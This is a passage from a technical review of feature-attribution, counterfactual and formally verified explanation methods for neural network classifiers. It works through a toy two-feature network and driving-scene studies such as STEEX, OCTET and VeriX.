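Because n is S(x′), substituting z = x′ into the condition proves the result. The saliency map describes the boundary better when the boundary is closer and the gradient is steadier.

For ReLU networks the bound can be very loose. In the example, the true gap between (−1, 0) and (−1, −3) is 3. But the gradient jumps by 3 at x2 = 1, which is 0.1 from the input, so λ must be at least 30. Since the boundary is 0.57 away, the proposition only limits the gap to about 17.

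Adversarially trained networks seem to have steadier gradients. Wang and colleagues compared each attribution with its boundary-based version on 1,500 ImageNet images, using ResNet50, a standard image network. The table gives the average length of the difference between the two attributions for an ordinarily trained network and for one trained against input changes of length up to 3.

| Attribution | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
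| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 8.48 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.07 | 0.69 |

Two other adversarially trained networks had saliency gaps of 2.25 and 1.61. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap fell from about 60 to 1.23. The average distance to the boundary was 2.62 in the adversarially trained ImageNet network, instead of 0.55. Under the proposition, the gap can be larger at a larger distance, which makes the fall more striking.

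These figures are raw lengths, though. If adversarial training made every gradient twenty times shorter without changing their directions, the gap would also shrink twentyfold, but the saliency map would rank features no better. The angle between the two vectors would be a fairer measure. The figures for ordinary training also include the images for which the search never crossed the boundary.

SmoothGrad, which takes less computation than retraining, averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Wang and colleagues prove for a one-layer network that more noise brings the averaged gradient at the input closer to the one at the boundary, and the trend also held for ResNet50 in a test on 500 images. In the two-feature network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 turns on the neuron in 42% of the copies, so SmoothGrad gives (−1, −1.26) and x2 is no longer missing.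 However, the theorem concerns the boundary of the smoothed network, which may differ from the boundary of the network in the car.

### Overlap with the object

Wang and colleagues tested whether boundary-based attributions are better explanations by using the boxes that human annotators had drawn around the objects in those 1,500 ImageNet images. One of their measures is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. Another, which they introduced, is the share of the attribution inside the box that is positive.

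| Method | Positive attribution inside the box: ordinary / adversarial training | Positive share within the box: ordinary / adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
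| BIG | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

BIG does well, but the boundary-based saliency map is no better than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough to capture the relevant features, which is why BIG collects gradients along a path. On the ordinarily trained network, SmoothGrad matches BIG on the first measure without searching for a boundary.

BIG's large lead on the second measure is less meaningful than it seems. The search for x′ changes pixels in whatever direction lowers the chosen class's score. Going back from x′ to x therefore tends to raise the score, and most pixels get positive attributions whether they belong to the dog or the lawn. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the choice of reference point may explain part of the result.

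More fundamentally, the test scores a heatmap higher for covering the object, so it measures faithfulness only if the network uses the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water and gets a low score. Yet that heatmap reveals a right answer reached for an irrelevant reason, which is the fault an engineer hopes to catch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too big. On the first measure, a uniform heatmap would also score the box's share of the picture, and they allowed boxes covering up to 80% of it. The test is better evidence that BIG produces tidy heatmaps than that it explains the network.

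### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME samples a neighbourhood of the input, so it can detect a boundary in another cell if the neighbourhood is wide enough. If the samples and their weights both follow a Gaussian curve, and LIME draws very many samples and keeps all the features, its score for a feature is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. For x2 at the input (0.5, 0.9), that is −3 times the weighted share of samples with x2 above 1.

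| Width (standard deviation) | Share with the neuron on | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2% | −1 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | 16% | −1 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 42% | −1 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 46% | −1 | −1.38 |

LIME ranks x1 as more important than x2 when the kernel width is below about 0.23, and x2 as more important when the width is above that. The input and the network are the same in both cases, and LIME's formula does not specify which width is correct.

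Random sampling adds a second source of variation. In about 79% of runs with a width of 0.05 and ten samples, all ten samples fall in the cell where the neuron is off, and x2 gets a score of exactly zero. In the other runs, its score is nonzero. Taking more samples reduces this variation, but each sample requires another query to the network, and some companies charge per query.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduces LINEX, a method that aims to stabilise attributions without extra queries. LINEX draws two random resamples from a single LIME neighbourhood and fits a linear function to each. The final attribution is the sum of two bounded contributions, one per resample. Each contribution is adjusted in turn to suit its own resample until neither can be improved. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, a feature gets zero if the two separate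 fits give it opposite signs, and gets the score that is smaller in magnitude if the signs agree.

They tested LINEX on five datasets and averaged the results over several neighbourhood widths. On Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, the average difference between the attributions of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 for LIME and 0.044 for LINEX. The linear functions matched the classifier about equally well, with errors of 0.015 and 0.013. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, LINEX matched the classifier less closely, with an error of 0.100 compared with 0.001 for a LIME variant that uses more realistic samples. Over all 40 comparisons, LINEX was significantly better than the other methods in 21 and worse in 5.

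The LINEX rule can leave out a feature whose effect changes sign nearby, which may be what a tester looking for faults near a boundary needs to see. In the two-feature network with a narrow neighbourhood, LINEX gives x2 zero whenever either resample misses the few samples above 1. It therefore returns (−1, 0) even more consistently than LIME does, and omits the feature closest to changing the decision. The rule suits the purpose Dhurandhar and colleagues emphasise, advising people how to obtain a different decision, because advice that flips from one applicant to the next is useless.

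### Two boundary points at the same distance

*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, by Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), links LIME's instability to the position of the boundary. Drawing partly on earlier work, they argue that the nearest boundary point influences LIME's result most. If several boundary points are about equally near, each run samples a different mixture of them, so the attributions vary.

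They derive a test from this. An input should have a stable attribution if its second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than its nearest. They took 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets, one of diabetes medical records and one artificial. They then ran LIME and KernelSHAP, a similar sampling method, repeatedly on these inputs to see how much the ranking of the features changed. Of the inputs that passed the test, 89.2% had stable rankings, and the test found 95.1% of the stable inputs.

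The numbers are good but harder to interpret than they look. Madaan and colleagues set the cut-off for "stable" separately for each dataset, and it is ten times looser for the artificial one. A continuous boundary also has no second-nearest point, because points right beside the nearest one are always almost as close, so the test depends on which points their random search happens to return. On the diabetes data, they counted an average of 3.67 boundary points within 5% of the smallest distance even for logistic regression, whose flat boundary has a single nearest point.

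Boundary-based attributions can also change abruptly where two separate pieces of the boundary are equally near. In the two-feature network, the input (1.31, 0.5) is 0.69 from both the vertical and the sloping piece. Slightly to the right of it, the nearest boundary point is on the vertical piece and BIG gives about (0.69, 0). Slightly to the left, the nearest point is on the sloping piece and BIG gives about (0.22, 0.47). The two inputs are almost identical and have the same decision and almost the same margin, but their top features differ. Such ties may be common for images, since Paiton and colleagues found boundary points at similar distances in many directions around a typical photograph.

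### An uncertainty for each attribution

Instead of trying to make attributions stable, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) attach a warning to the unstable ones. Their method in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* is called GPEC. It takes a set of inputs with known attributions and estimates how well they predict the attribution of a new input x*. The tool for this is a Gaussian process, a form of regression that returns a variance along with each prediction:

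V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here k lists the similarities between x* and the known inputs, K lists the similarities among the known inputs, σ² is the random variation of the attribution method, and I is the identity matrix. The formula starts from the full uncertainty and subtracts the reduction due to the known attributions, so an input with no similar neighbours keeps a high variance.

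GPEC is sensitive to boundaries because of how it measures similarity. The similarity between two points on the boundary is exp(−λd), where λ is a constant and d is the length of the shortest path between them along the boundary. For two arbitrary inputs, GPEC averages these similarities over sampled boundary points, giving more weight to those near each input. For neural networks, it gets the boundary points from an adapted version of DeepDIG.

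In the two-feature network, the boundary points (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) are 2.12 apart in a straight line but 2.58 apart along the boundary, because the path goes round the corner at (2, 1). With λ = 1, the bend lowers their similarity from 0.12 to 0.08. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat part of the boundary lowers the similarity of every pair of inputs. An attribution near a twisted boundary therefore gives GPEC little information about its neighbours, and the uncertainty goes up.

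To test this on real data, Hill and colleagues trained each classifier several times with increasing penalties on complexity, which should smooth the boundary. GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 on German credit records and from 0.236 to 0.078 on handwritten digits, but barely changed on CIFAR-10, from 0.029 to 0.028. A version of LIME estimates its own sampling error without reference to the boundary, and that estimate fell by a similar proportion on the digits, from 2.452 to 0.737. The clearest evidence that GPEC measures something new therefore comes from the tabular datasets, where the rival estimates mostly stayed flat.

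Once trained, GPEC is quick, taking 12.9 seconds for 100 digits against more than 41,000 for the LIME version. But training requires sampling the boundary first, and Hill and colleagues name the quality of that sampling as a limitation. The penalty test also does not show whether highly uncertain attributions are more often wrong. An engineer can use the uncertainty to decide which heatmaps to distrust, but low uncertainty only means that similar inputs should have similar attributions. If the gradient misses the boundary for all of those inputs, their attributions will agree and the uncertainty can still be low.

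### Guarantees for the selected features

A more recent approach checks the decision itself while varying how much of the input the network receives. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) reduce an attribution to its highest-scoring features and mask everything else. They call the attribution stable if the decision stays the same when some of the masked features are restored. In one of their examples, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a network to classify it as "loggerhead sea turtle". Uncovering three more parts changed the classification to "coral reef".

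An earlier guarantee, which Jin and colleagues call hard stability, requires that no addition of up to r features changes the decision. Checking every addition quickly becomes impractical as r grows. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and keep the top quarter, which leaves 147 masked patches and more than half a million ways to uncover up to three of them. Previous certificates avoided checking every addition by averaging the network's output over randomly masked inputs. Averaging changes the network and lowers its accuracy, and the certificates covered only small additions.

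Soft stability instead asks for the proportion of additions that leave the decision unchanged. An engineer can estimate it by testing N random additions. The estimate is within ε of the true proportion with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 additions are enough, regardless of the number of patches and the size of the network. If the engineer only wants to show that changes are rare, 59 additions are enough. If none of them changes the decision, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all additions would. Neither result guarantees that a particular addition will leave the decision unchanged.

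On 2,000 ImageNet images, LIME and the related method SHAP selected more stable sets of patches than gradient-based methods, and every method beat a random selection. For a language model that classified tweets, the differences between methods were much smaller.

The guarantee covers masked versions of one input, not inputs on the other side of a nearby boundary. In the two-feature network, suppose that masking sets a feature to zero. If an attribution selects only x1 at (0.5, 0.9), the masked input is (0.5, 0), which the network assigns to class A. Unmasking x2 restores the original input, which is also assigned to class A. The selection is therefore perfectly stable, with a proportion of 1, even though it omits x2, the feature that needs the smaller change to reverse the decision.

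## Explaining a decision by the change that would reverse it

An attribution for the input (0.5, 0.9) gives x2 a score, but the engineer still has to work out what the score means for the decision. A counterfactual explanation, such as "the two-feature network would have chosen B if x2 had been above 1.5", is easier to read because it uses the units of the input.

Most methods look for the smallest change that has this effect. For a network that assigns the class f(x) to an input x, and a distance d between inputs, they look for the x′ that minimises

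d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

*Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) credits Wachter and colleagues with turning counterfactual explanations into an optimisation problem. Methods for images usually replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

L(x′, y) + λ · d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the network gives x′ a high probability of the desired class y. The constant λ sets how heavily distance counts.

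### How the distance decides the story

The smallest change that reverses a decision depends on how distance is measured. In the earlier two-feature network, the smallest such change from (0.5, 0.9) is (0.18, 0.54) if we measure by straight-line distance, and a rise of 0.6 in x2 alone if we measure by the sum of the changes.

The sum of the changes also depends on the units. If someone records x2 in units a third as large, its values triple and the required change in x2 becomes 1.8. The smallest change is then to raise x1 alone by 1.5, even though the network behaves the same. This switch happens once the values of x2 grow by more than a factor of 2.5. Dividing each feature by its typical variation in the data removes the dependence on units, but that is also a choice of distance.

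### Flip points

Strictly speaking, there is no smallest change that gives a different class. In the example, x2 = 1.51 gives B and so does x2 = 1.501, and there is always a closer value that still gives B. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, raise this objection to Wachter and colleagues' definition. They instead search for the nearest point on the decision boundary, which they call the closest flip point. They leave the choice of distance measure to practitioners who know the data, and use straight-line distance for images.

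Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried this on a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. They represented each image by 200 wavelet coefficients, which summarise its structure, instead of by its pixels. The smaller input makes the search easier, but the search can still return a flip point that is not the closest. To guard against this, they ran several optimisation programs, which almost always gave the same result.

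They then checked a common shortcut that estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient. This estimate is exact for a linear network. For images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, it was too small by a factor of about 2, and for more distant images, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. In the two-feature network, the estimate is too large at (0.5, 0.9) and too small at (3, 1.05).

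Following the gradient's direction until the decision changed worked much better. The resulting distance was on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, though for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid pixel values first. But the gradient often pointed in a very different direction from the closest flip point, and the angle between them tended to grow with distance. This is a problem for counterfactual explanations, which consist of the direction, because two changes of almost equal length can alter different features. A tester who only wants to know how far away the boundary is can still use the gradient's direction.

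Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also measured the two classes' scores along straight lines between flip points. The scores diverged, whereas on a flat boundary they would have stayed equal. From this the researchers conclude that LIME's linear fit can give unreliable explanations. Their evidence is indirect because they measured the shape of one small network's boundary, not the quality of LIME's output.

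Adversarial attacks cannot replace the search for the closest flip point. For one image, an attack limited to a change of 0.5 stopped at 0.494, while the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so the same attack could not have reversed the decision.

### Invisible changes and readable ones

The smallest change that reverses a decision about a photograph is usually invisible to people. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels contains 393,216 numbers. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size. Shifting every number by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction moves the score the desired way, has the same effect as changing 1,542 numbers over their full range. Those 1,542 numbers would fill a patch of about 23 by 23 pixels, and the patch would have to be larger if any of them changed by less than the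 full range. If the full range counts as 1, the faint change has a straight-line distance of 2.5 from the original image and the patch a distance of 39. A search for the smallest change therefore picks the faint one, although the patch could be a traffic light that a person would recognise at once.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are "formally equivalent" to adversarial examples. They attribute the difference to semantics, or what the changed parts mean to a person. An adversarial change is still useful to a tester, because it reveals a fault if the decision changes while the picture looks the same. But she cannot tell from it whether the network was reacting to the traffic light, the road or the sky.

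To get readable changes, most methods search through the images that a generator G can produce. The generator turns a code z, a list of numbers, into an image. If z₀ is the code of the original image, the search minimises

L(G(z), y) + λ · d(z, z₀).

If the search changes a generator's input code instead of the pixels, it cannot return a faint pattern spread over the whole image unless the generator can produce one. Distance then measures how much the code changes, and a small change may alter the colour of a car. Mimicry mixes codes for the same reason when it generates boundary tests.

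### Repainting a street scene

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to driving images from BDD100K and a network that decides whether the car can move forward or has to stop or slow down. STEEX first divides the image into regions such as road, car, traffic light and building, and computes a separate code for each category. The search changes these codes without changing the regions' outlines, so a traffic light can turn green but no car can move or disappear. An engineer can also restrict the search to one category.

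In one scene, the network decided to stop. The first counterfactual turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front, so it did not show whether reversing the decision required both changes. When Jacob and colleagues let STEEX change only the traffic light, the network decided to move forward even though a stopped car still blocked the way. Restricting the search to buildings showed that green gleams on facades could also make the network move forward, and red gleams could make it stop.

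STEEX reversed more than 99.5% of decisions for each of the five classifiers that Jacob and colleagues tested. Its driving images also looked more realistic than those of an older method, Progressive Exaggeration, scoring 58.8 against 141.6 on the Fréchet Inception Distance. This distance compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Neither the reversal rate nor the distance measures whether the changes show what the network relies on.

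Jacob and colleagues came closer to that with a test on faces. They trained three classifiers to recognise young people, giving one only the top of each picture, another the middle and another the bottom. STEEX changed hats and hair more for the top classifier than for the other two. It changed noses, glasses and eyes most for the middle classifier, and necks, necklaces and clothes most for the bottom one. The explanations therefore reflected a known difference between the networks, though a much cruder one than a weakness for green facades.

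### Moving the cars

STEEX keeps the layout fixed, so it can't test whether the gap to the car in front affects the decision. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds each scene from 40 blobs. Each blob has a position, size, shape, angle and style, and usually corresponds to one element of the scene. OCTET can move, restyle, remove or add blobs.

Its distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all blobs. This kind of distance led to a change in x2 alone in the two-feature network, and here it tends to limit the change to a few objects. STEEX squares the changes, which tends to spread them out. Its codes also apply to a whole category, so it tends to restyle every car when only one matters.

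Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to explain a network that judges whether the car can go left. In one scene, moving the parked cars on the left closer reversed the decision, as did moving just one yellow car or painting a double line on the road. In another scene, the network did not decide to stop even though the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but it did decide to stop once OCTET added brake lights to another vehicle. Zemni and colleagues call this result unexpected and suggest investigating the network further.

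They also ran a user study with a deliberately flawed network. It judged whether the car could turn right, but cars on the left side of the road could also affect its decision. Forty participants looked at images with the network's decisions, and half the participants also saw counterfactuals from OCTET. All forty then predicted the network's decisions on new images, without explanations, and described what they had understood.

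| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With counterfactuals | 70% | 13 of 20 |
| Without | 52.5% | 0 of 20 |

This is stronger evidence than realism scores, because people found a fault that they would otherwise have missed. But the other group had no explanations, so the study does not show that counterfactuals work better than heatmaps. The study also generously counted everyone who used the word "left" as having found the flaw, and seven people who saw the counterfactuals still missed it.

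### Faster searches and what they leave out

Several newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds some noise to the original photograph, then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the desired class. In driving scenes, a mask limits each step to roughly the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients. Guo and colleagues report that the method runs more than 30 times faster than their baseline.

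*SAFE* (2023), which works on driving scenes, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also use a heatmap or similar explanation to choose where to edit. This keeps the changes compact, but it can carry over the weakness of the saliency map. At (0.5, 0.9), the gradient for x2 is zero. If the mask allowed only the feature with the larger gradient to change, x2 would stay fixed and the search would end at (2, 0.9), missing the much closer boundary. Recomputing the mask at each step, as MaskDiME does, would not help here, because the neuron never switches on while x2 stays at 0.9.

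*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) tries to avoid changing spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data without being a reason for it. That makes sense for an explanation meant to look plausible to a passenger, but a tester wants spurious features to be changed. The gleaming facades are one such feature, and a method that left them unchanged would hide the fault.

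*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the carmaker Stellantis, returns to editing pixels directly. Its network learns to move an image gradually towards a desired class, and reportedly needs much less computation than earlier generators. That reduction matters because a tester learns more from counterfactuals for thousands of scenes than from a few striking examples.

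### When a reversed decision is a fault

A reversed decision is a fault only if the new decision is wrong for the changed input. When STEEX turned the light green and left the stopped car in place, the right decision was still to stop, so "move forward" was a fault. Painting a green gleam on a facade doesn't change the right decision either. But when OCTET moved parked cars into the space on the left, going left may have become impossible, and in that case it would have been dangerous for the network not to change its decision.

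The two-feature network is required to change its decision from A to B at x1 = 2, whatever the value of x2. Raising x1 from 0.5 to just above 2 reverses the decision correctly. Raising x2 alone above 1.5 also reverses it, as does a step just beyond the combined change of (0.18, 0.54), but both reversals are wrong because x1 is still below 2. An engineer who saw only the counterfactual for x1 would conclude that the network meets its requirements.

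A tester can use a specified threshold to settle such cases if the relevant quantity can be measured. The driver-monitoring network, for example, has a threshold at 67.5 degrees. If a search starts from an eye at 66 degrees and has to turn it by 4 degrees instead of 1.5 to change the decision, the learned boundary is in the wrong place. To notice this, the tester needs the angle of the edited eye, which an image generator does not necessarily provide.

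Many images have no such rule. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for verifiers, programs that either find a small change that reverses a decision or prove that none exists within a given distance. Verifiers count every reversal as a violation. The paper shows a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit resembles a 6, so a person might accept either answer.

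They therefore define an oracle O that assigns each image the set of labels a domain expert would accept. A reversal at x′ is a false positive if the network's new label belongs to O(x′), and a real violation otherwise. Because no expert can label thousands of images, they replace the oracle with a vote among other networks. A label counts as acceptable if at least three of nine networks choose it for MNIST digits, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10 photographs.

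Afzal and colleagues then checked the votes by hand for one network per dataset. Their counts give the following picture.

| Reversals found by the verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 695 | 615 |
| New label acceptable to the vote | 48 | 12 |
| New label acceptable to a person | 79 | 35 |
| New label acceptable to both | 35 | 8 |

The manual check showed that 11.4% of the MNIST reversals and 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 reversals were false positives. (The paper reports 12.86% for MNIST, which is inconsistent with its counts and its own figure of 88.63% for real violations.) Afzal and colleagues correctly conclude that ordinary robustness checks can be too strict, but roughly nine in ten reversals were real violations, so a tester who dismissed reversals as borderline cases would usually be wrong.

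The vote was a poor substitute for human judgement. It accepted fewer than half of the acceptable reversals on MNIST and fewer than a quarter of those on CIFAR-10. More seriously, it also accepted 13 real violations on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and if three of the nine make it, the mistake counts as an acceptable label. This risk is probably greatest for corner cases, where all the networks have little relevant training data.

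In another experiment, Afzal and colleagues had the verifier look only for labels that the vote rejected for the original image. On the same MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 reversals, and the verifier proved 307 images safe instead of 294. But "safe" now means that the network stays within the labels accepted by the vote, so an image can be proved safe even if the network gives it a wrong label that the vote accepted.

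### One counterfactual among many

A counterfactual shows that the network is sensitive to a particular change at a particular input. Anyone can check this by running the network on both versions. With a generator, G(z₀) is only an approximate copy of the original photograph, and Jacob and colleagues note that regions outside the chosen category can differ slightly as a result. The tester should first confirm that the network makes the same decision on the unedited copy as on the photograph. Otherwise the copying error, rather than the green light, may have caused the reversal.

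A single counterfactual does not show whether other changes would also reverse the decision. Jacob and colleagues expect many such changes in a complex scene, from road markings to visibility, and they fixed the layout partly to keep the number manageable. Repeating the search with other categories or another distance will find more, but only a proof covering a whole range of inputs can rule out any others.

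A single counterfactual also doesn't show whether the sensitivity it reveals matters in use. A green gleam that reverses one decision might reverse the decision in one scene in ten or one in a million. In *GIFT*, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by collecting counterfactuals for many images and using language models to turn them into general statements about the classifier. They then edit images to measure how much each proposed factor affects the classifier's decisions, and report finding unexpected biases, including in driving scenes. Such a test estimates how often a change reverses a decision when the change is present, but estimating how often green gleams occur on real streets requires data from the road.

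An engineer who already suspects a particular dependence can skip the search and make the change directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) automates this step to study features inside a driving network. A language model that can read images picks at most one edit per scene from a fixed list, which includes turning a light from green to red and removing a pedestrian, and an image editor carries it out. The list keeps the edits meaningful, but the procedure can't reveal a dependence on anything the list omits, such as the facades.

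*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses direct edits to test networks that generate written reasoning before planning a path. The procedure removes the object that the reasoning cites as relevant, runs the network again, and compares the shift in the planned path with the shift caused by blanking the camera image. If the path hardly moves, the written reason may have had little to do with the plan. But a car that stops for a pedestrian at a red light should stay stopped even without the pedestrian, so the tester has to check the rest of the scene before calling the reason false.

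## Explanations with mathematical guarantees

Finding one counterfactual does not rule out others, but a verifier can prove that a stated range of inputs contains no others. Several methods turn such proofs into explanations by identifying which features must keep their values for the proof to succeed.

### Sufficient explanations within a range

Take an input x with the decision f(x). Hold the features in a set S at their values in x, and let every other feature move by up to ε. S is a sufficient explanation within the range ε if no such movement changes the decision:

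f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′_i = x_i for i in S and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for i not in S.

The set of all features always meets this definition, since no feature is then free to change. An explanation becomes informative when it is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its features would allow the decision to change.

Early work on sufficient explanations let the free features vary without limit. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) find this too coarse to be useful and adopt the limit ε from La Malfa and colleagues (2021), who studied language models. La Malfa's group gave each feature a penalty and looked for the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty, which they called an optimal robust explanation. In their experiments, they mainly swapped words for one of a few close neighbours, so each text had a finite number of variants. Pixel brightness varies continuously, so a proof about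 images has to cover infinitely many variants.

Wu and colleagues call any minimal set "optimal," even if a smaller sufficient set exists. They judge that finding the smallest set takes too much computation for large networks and images.

### Freeing one feature at a time

VeriX finds a minimal set of features to hold fixed by testing features one at a time. It puts the features in some order and starts with all of them fixed. It frees the first one and uses a verifier to check whether moving that feature by up to ε can change the decision. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds an input with a different decision, VeriX fixes the feature permanently and keeps that input as a counterfactual. It repeats the check for each remaining feature, letting all the features it has already freed move at the same time.

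The features still fixed after one pass are the explanation, and each has its own counterfactual. The set is minimal because a feature that fails the test when few others are free also fails when more are free.

For the input (0.5, 0.9) of the two-feature network, we can do the verifier's calculation by hand. Raising a feature never raises the margin, so the margin is lowest when every free feature moves up by the full ε. The table gives this lowest margin in each case. A negative margin means the decision can change from A to B.

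| ε | x1 and x2 free | Only x1 free | Only x2 free | Minimal explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Nothing fixed |
| 0.55 | −0.4 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | x2 |

At ε = 0.55, the explanation depends on which feature VeriX tries to free first. If it starts with x1, it can free x1 because the margin stays at 0.95 or more. When it then tries to free x2 as well, the verifier returns the input (1.05, 1.45), which is classified as B, so VeriX keeps x2 fixed. If it starts with x2, it frees x2 and keeps x1 fixed. Both explanations are correct and minimal. At ε = 0.7, both orders give x2 as the explanation. From ε = 1.5 upwards, both features have to stay fixed.

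So "the network decided A because of x2" is an incomplete report of this result. The engineer has to add the range, and should try more than one order before concluding that a feature left out of the explanation doesn't matter.

With ε = 0.55 or 0.7, x1 stays below the threshold of 2, so no feature would need to be held fixed if the network met the requirements. Any feature in the explanation is therefore a sign of a fault. But an engineer who got x1 as the explanation at ε = 0.55 might well be reassured, since x1 is the feature the requirements mention. The counterfactual is more revealing here, because the network assigns B to (1.05, 1.45) although x1 is far below 2.

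### Choosing the order and the range

VeriX orders pixels by a quick sensitivity test, which sets each pixel to zero or inverts its brightness and records how much the score of the chosen class changes. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first, because the pixels it tries early are tested while the fewest others can vary, which gives them the best chance of staying free.

Wu and colleagues compared this order with random ones on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, VeriX fixed an average of 180.6 pixels per MNIST image, compared with 294.2 for a random order. For the traffic signs, ε was 0.5% and the averages were 357.0 and 383.5. A random order still gives a valid guarantee, but its explanation includes many pixels that another order would have freed.

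The range has an even stronger effect. For one handwritten 0, no pixel had to stay fixed at ε = 1%. The explanation grew as ε increased, although some pixels could still take any brightness. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it stays free, so that one picture shows the engineer how the explanation grows, rather than showing it at a single arbitrary ε.

The explanations for digits also included black background pixels. An image is recognizable as a 2 partly because it lacks the stroke down the left side that would make it look like a 0. A person marking the important parts of a digit would probably mark the strokes, so a sufficient explanation can look odd and still be right about the network.

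VeriX is slower than Anchors, an older method that divides an image into segments and uses sampling to pick some that almost always preserve the decision. VeriX took 175 seconds per MNIST image and 854 per traffic sign, while Anchors took 13 and 26. But explanations found by sampling can be badly wrong. When Wu and colleagues kept the segments that Anchors had chosen for a "keep right" sign and replaced the background, the network classified the result as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

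They also overlaid other images on the unselected parts of 100 explanations per dataset, up to 1,000 times each. Only 37 of the Anchors explanations for MNIST and 15 for GTSRB preserved the decision every time. Their table lists 100% for VeriX, but that figure covers only changes of at most ε, which are far smaller than an overlaid image. The comparison therefore shows that Anchors is unreliable under large changes, but not that VeriX is reliable under them.

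### VeriX+

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves both the order and the number of checks with a tool called VeriX+. To rank the pixels, VeriX+ varies one pixel at a time by up to ε, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the chosen class, and puts the pixels with the highest bounds first.

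The two-feature network shows why this can help. Class A always scores 2, so we apply both rankings to the margin. Setting x2 to zero leaves the margin unchanged, while setting x1 to zero changes it by 0.5. The older test therefore ranks x2 as less sensitive, frees it first, and returns x1 as the explanation at ε = 0.55. The lower bounds from the table are 0.95 for x1 and 0.15 for x2, so VeriX+ frees x1 first and returns x2, which can reverse the decision alone with a smaller change than x1 needs.

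To save time, VeriX+ tries to free half of the remaining features with a single check. If the check fails, it splits that half again. The feature order and the final explanation stay the same, and a large block of irrelevant background takes one check instead of hundreds. But when nearly every feature has to stay fixed, this can take more checks than testing features one by one. VeriX+ also tests the most likely rival classes first, because a check can stop as soon as it finds an input that the network assigns to any rival class.

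The table compares the original method with VeriX+ on fully connected and convolutional networks, with ε at 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. Each cell gives the average number of fixed pixels and the average time.

| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 pixels, 92 s | 179.5 pixels, 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 pixels, 439 s | 100.8 pixels, 42 s |
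| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 pixels, 615 s | 333.6 pixels, 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 pixels, 1,898 s | 355.8 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 pixels, 438 s | 465.8 pixels, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 pixels, 1,617 s | 553.5 pixels, 371 s |

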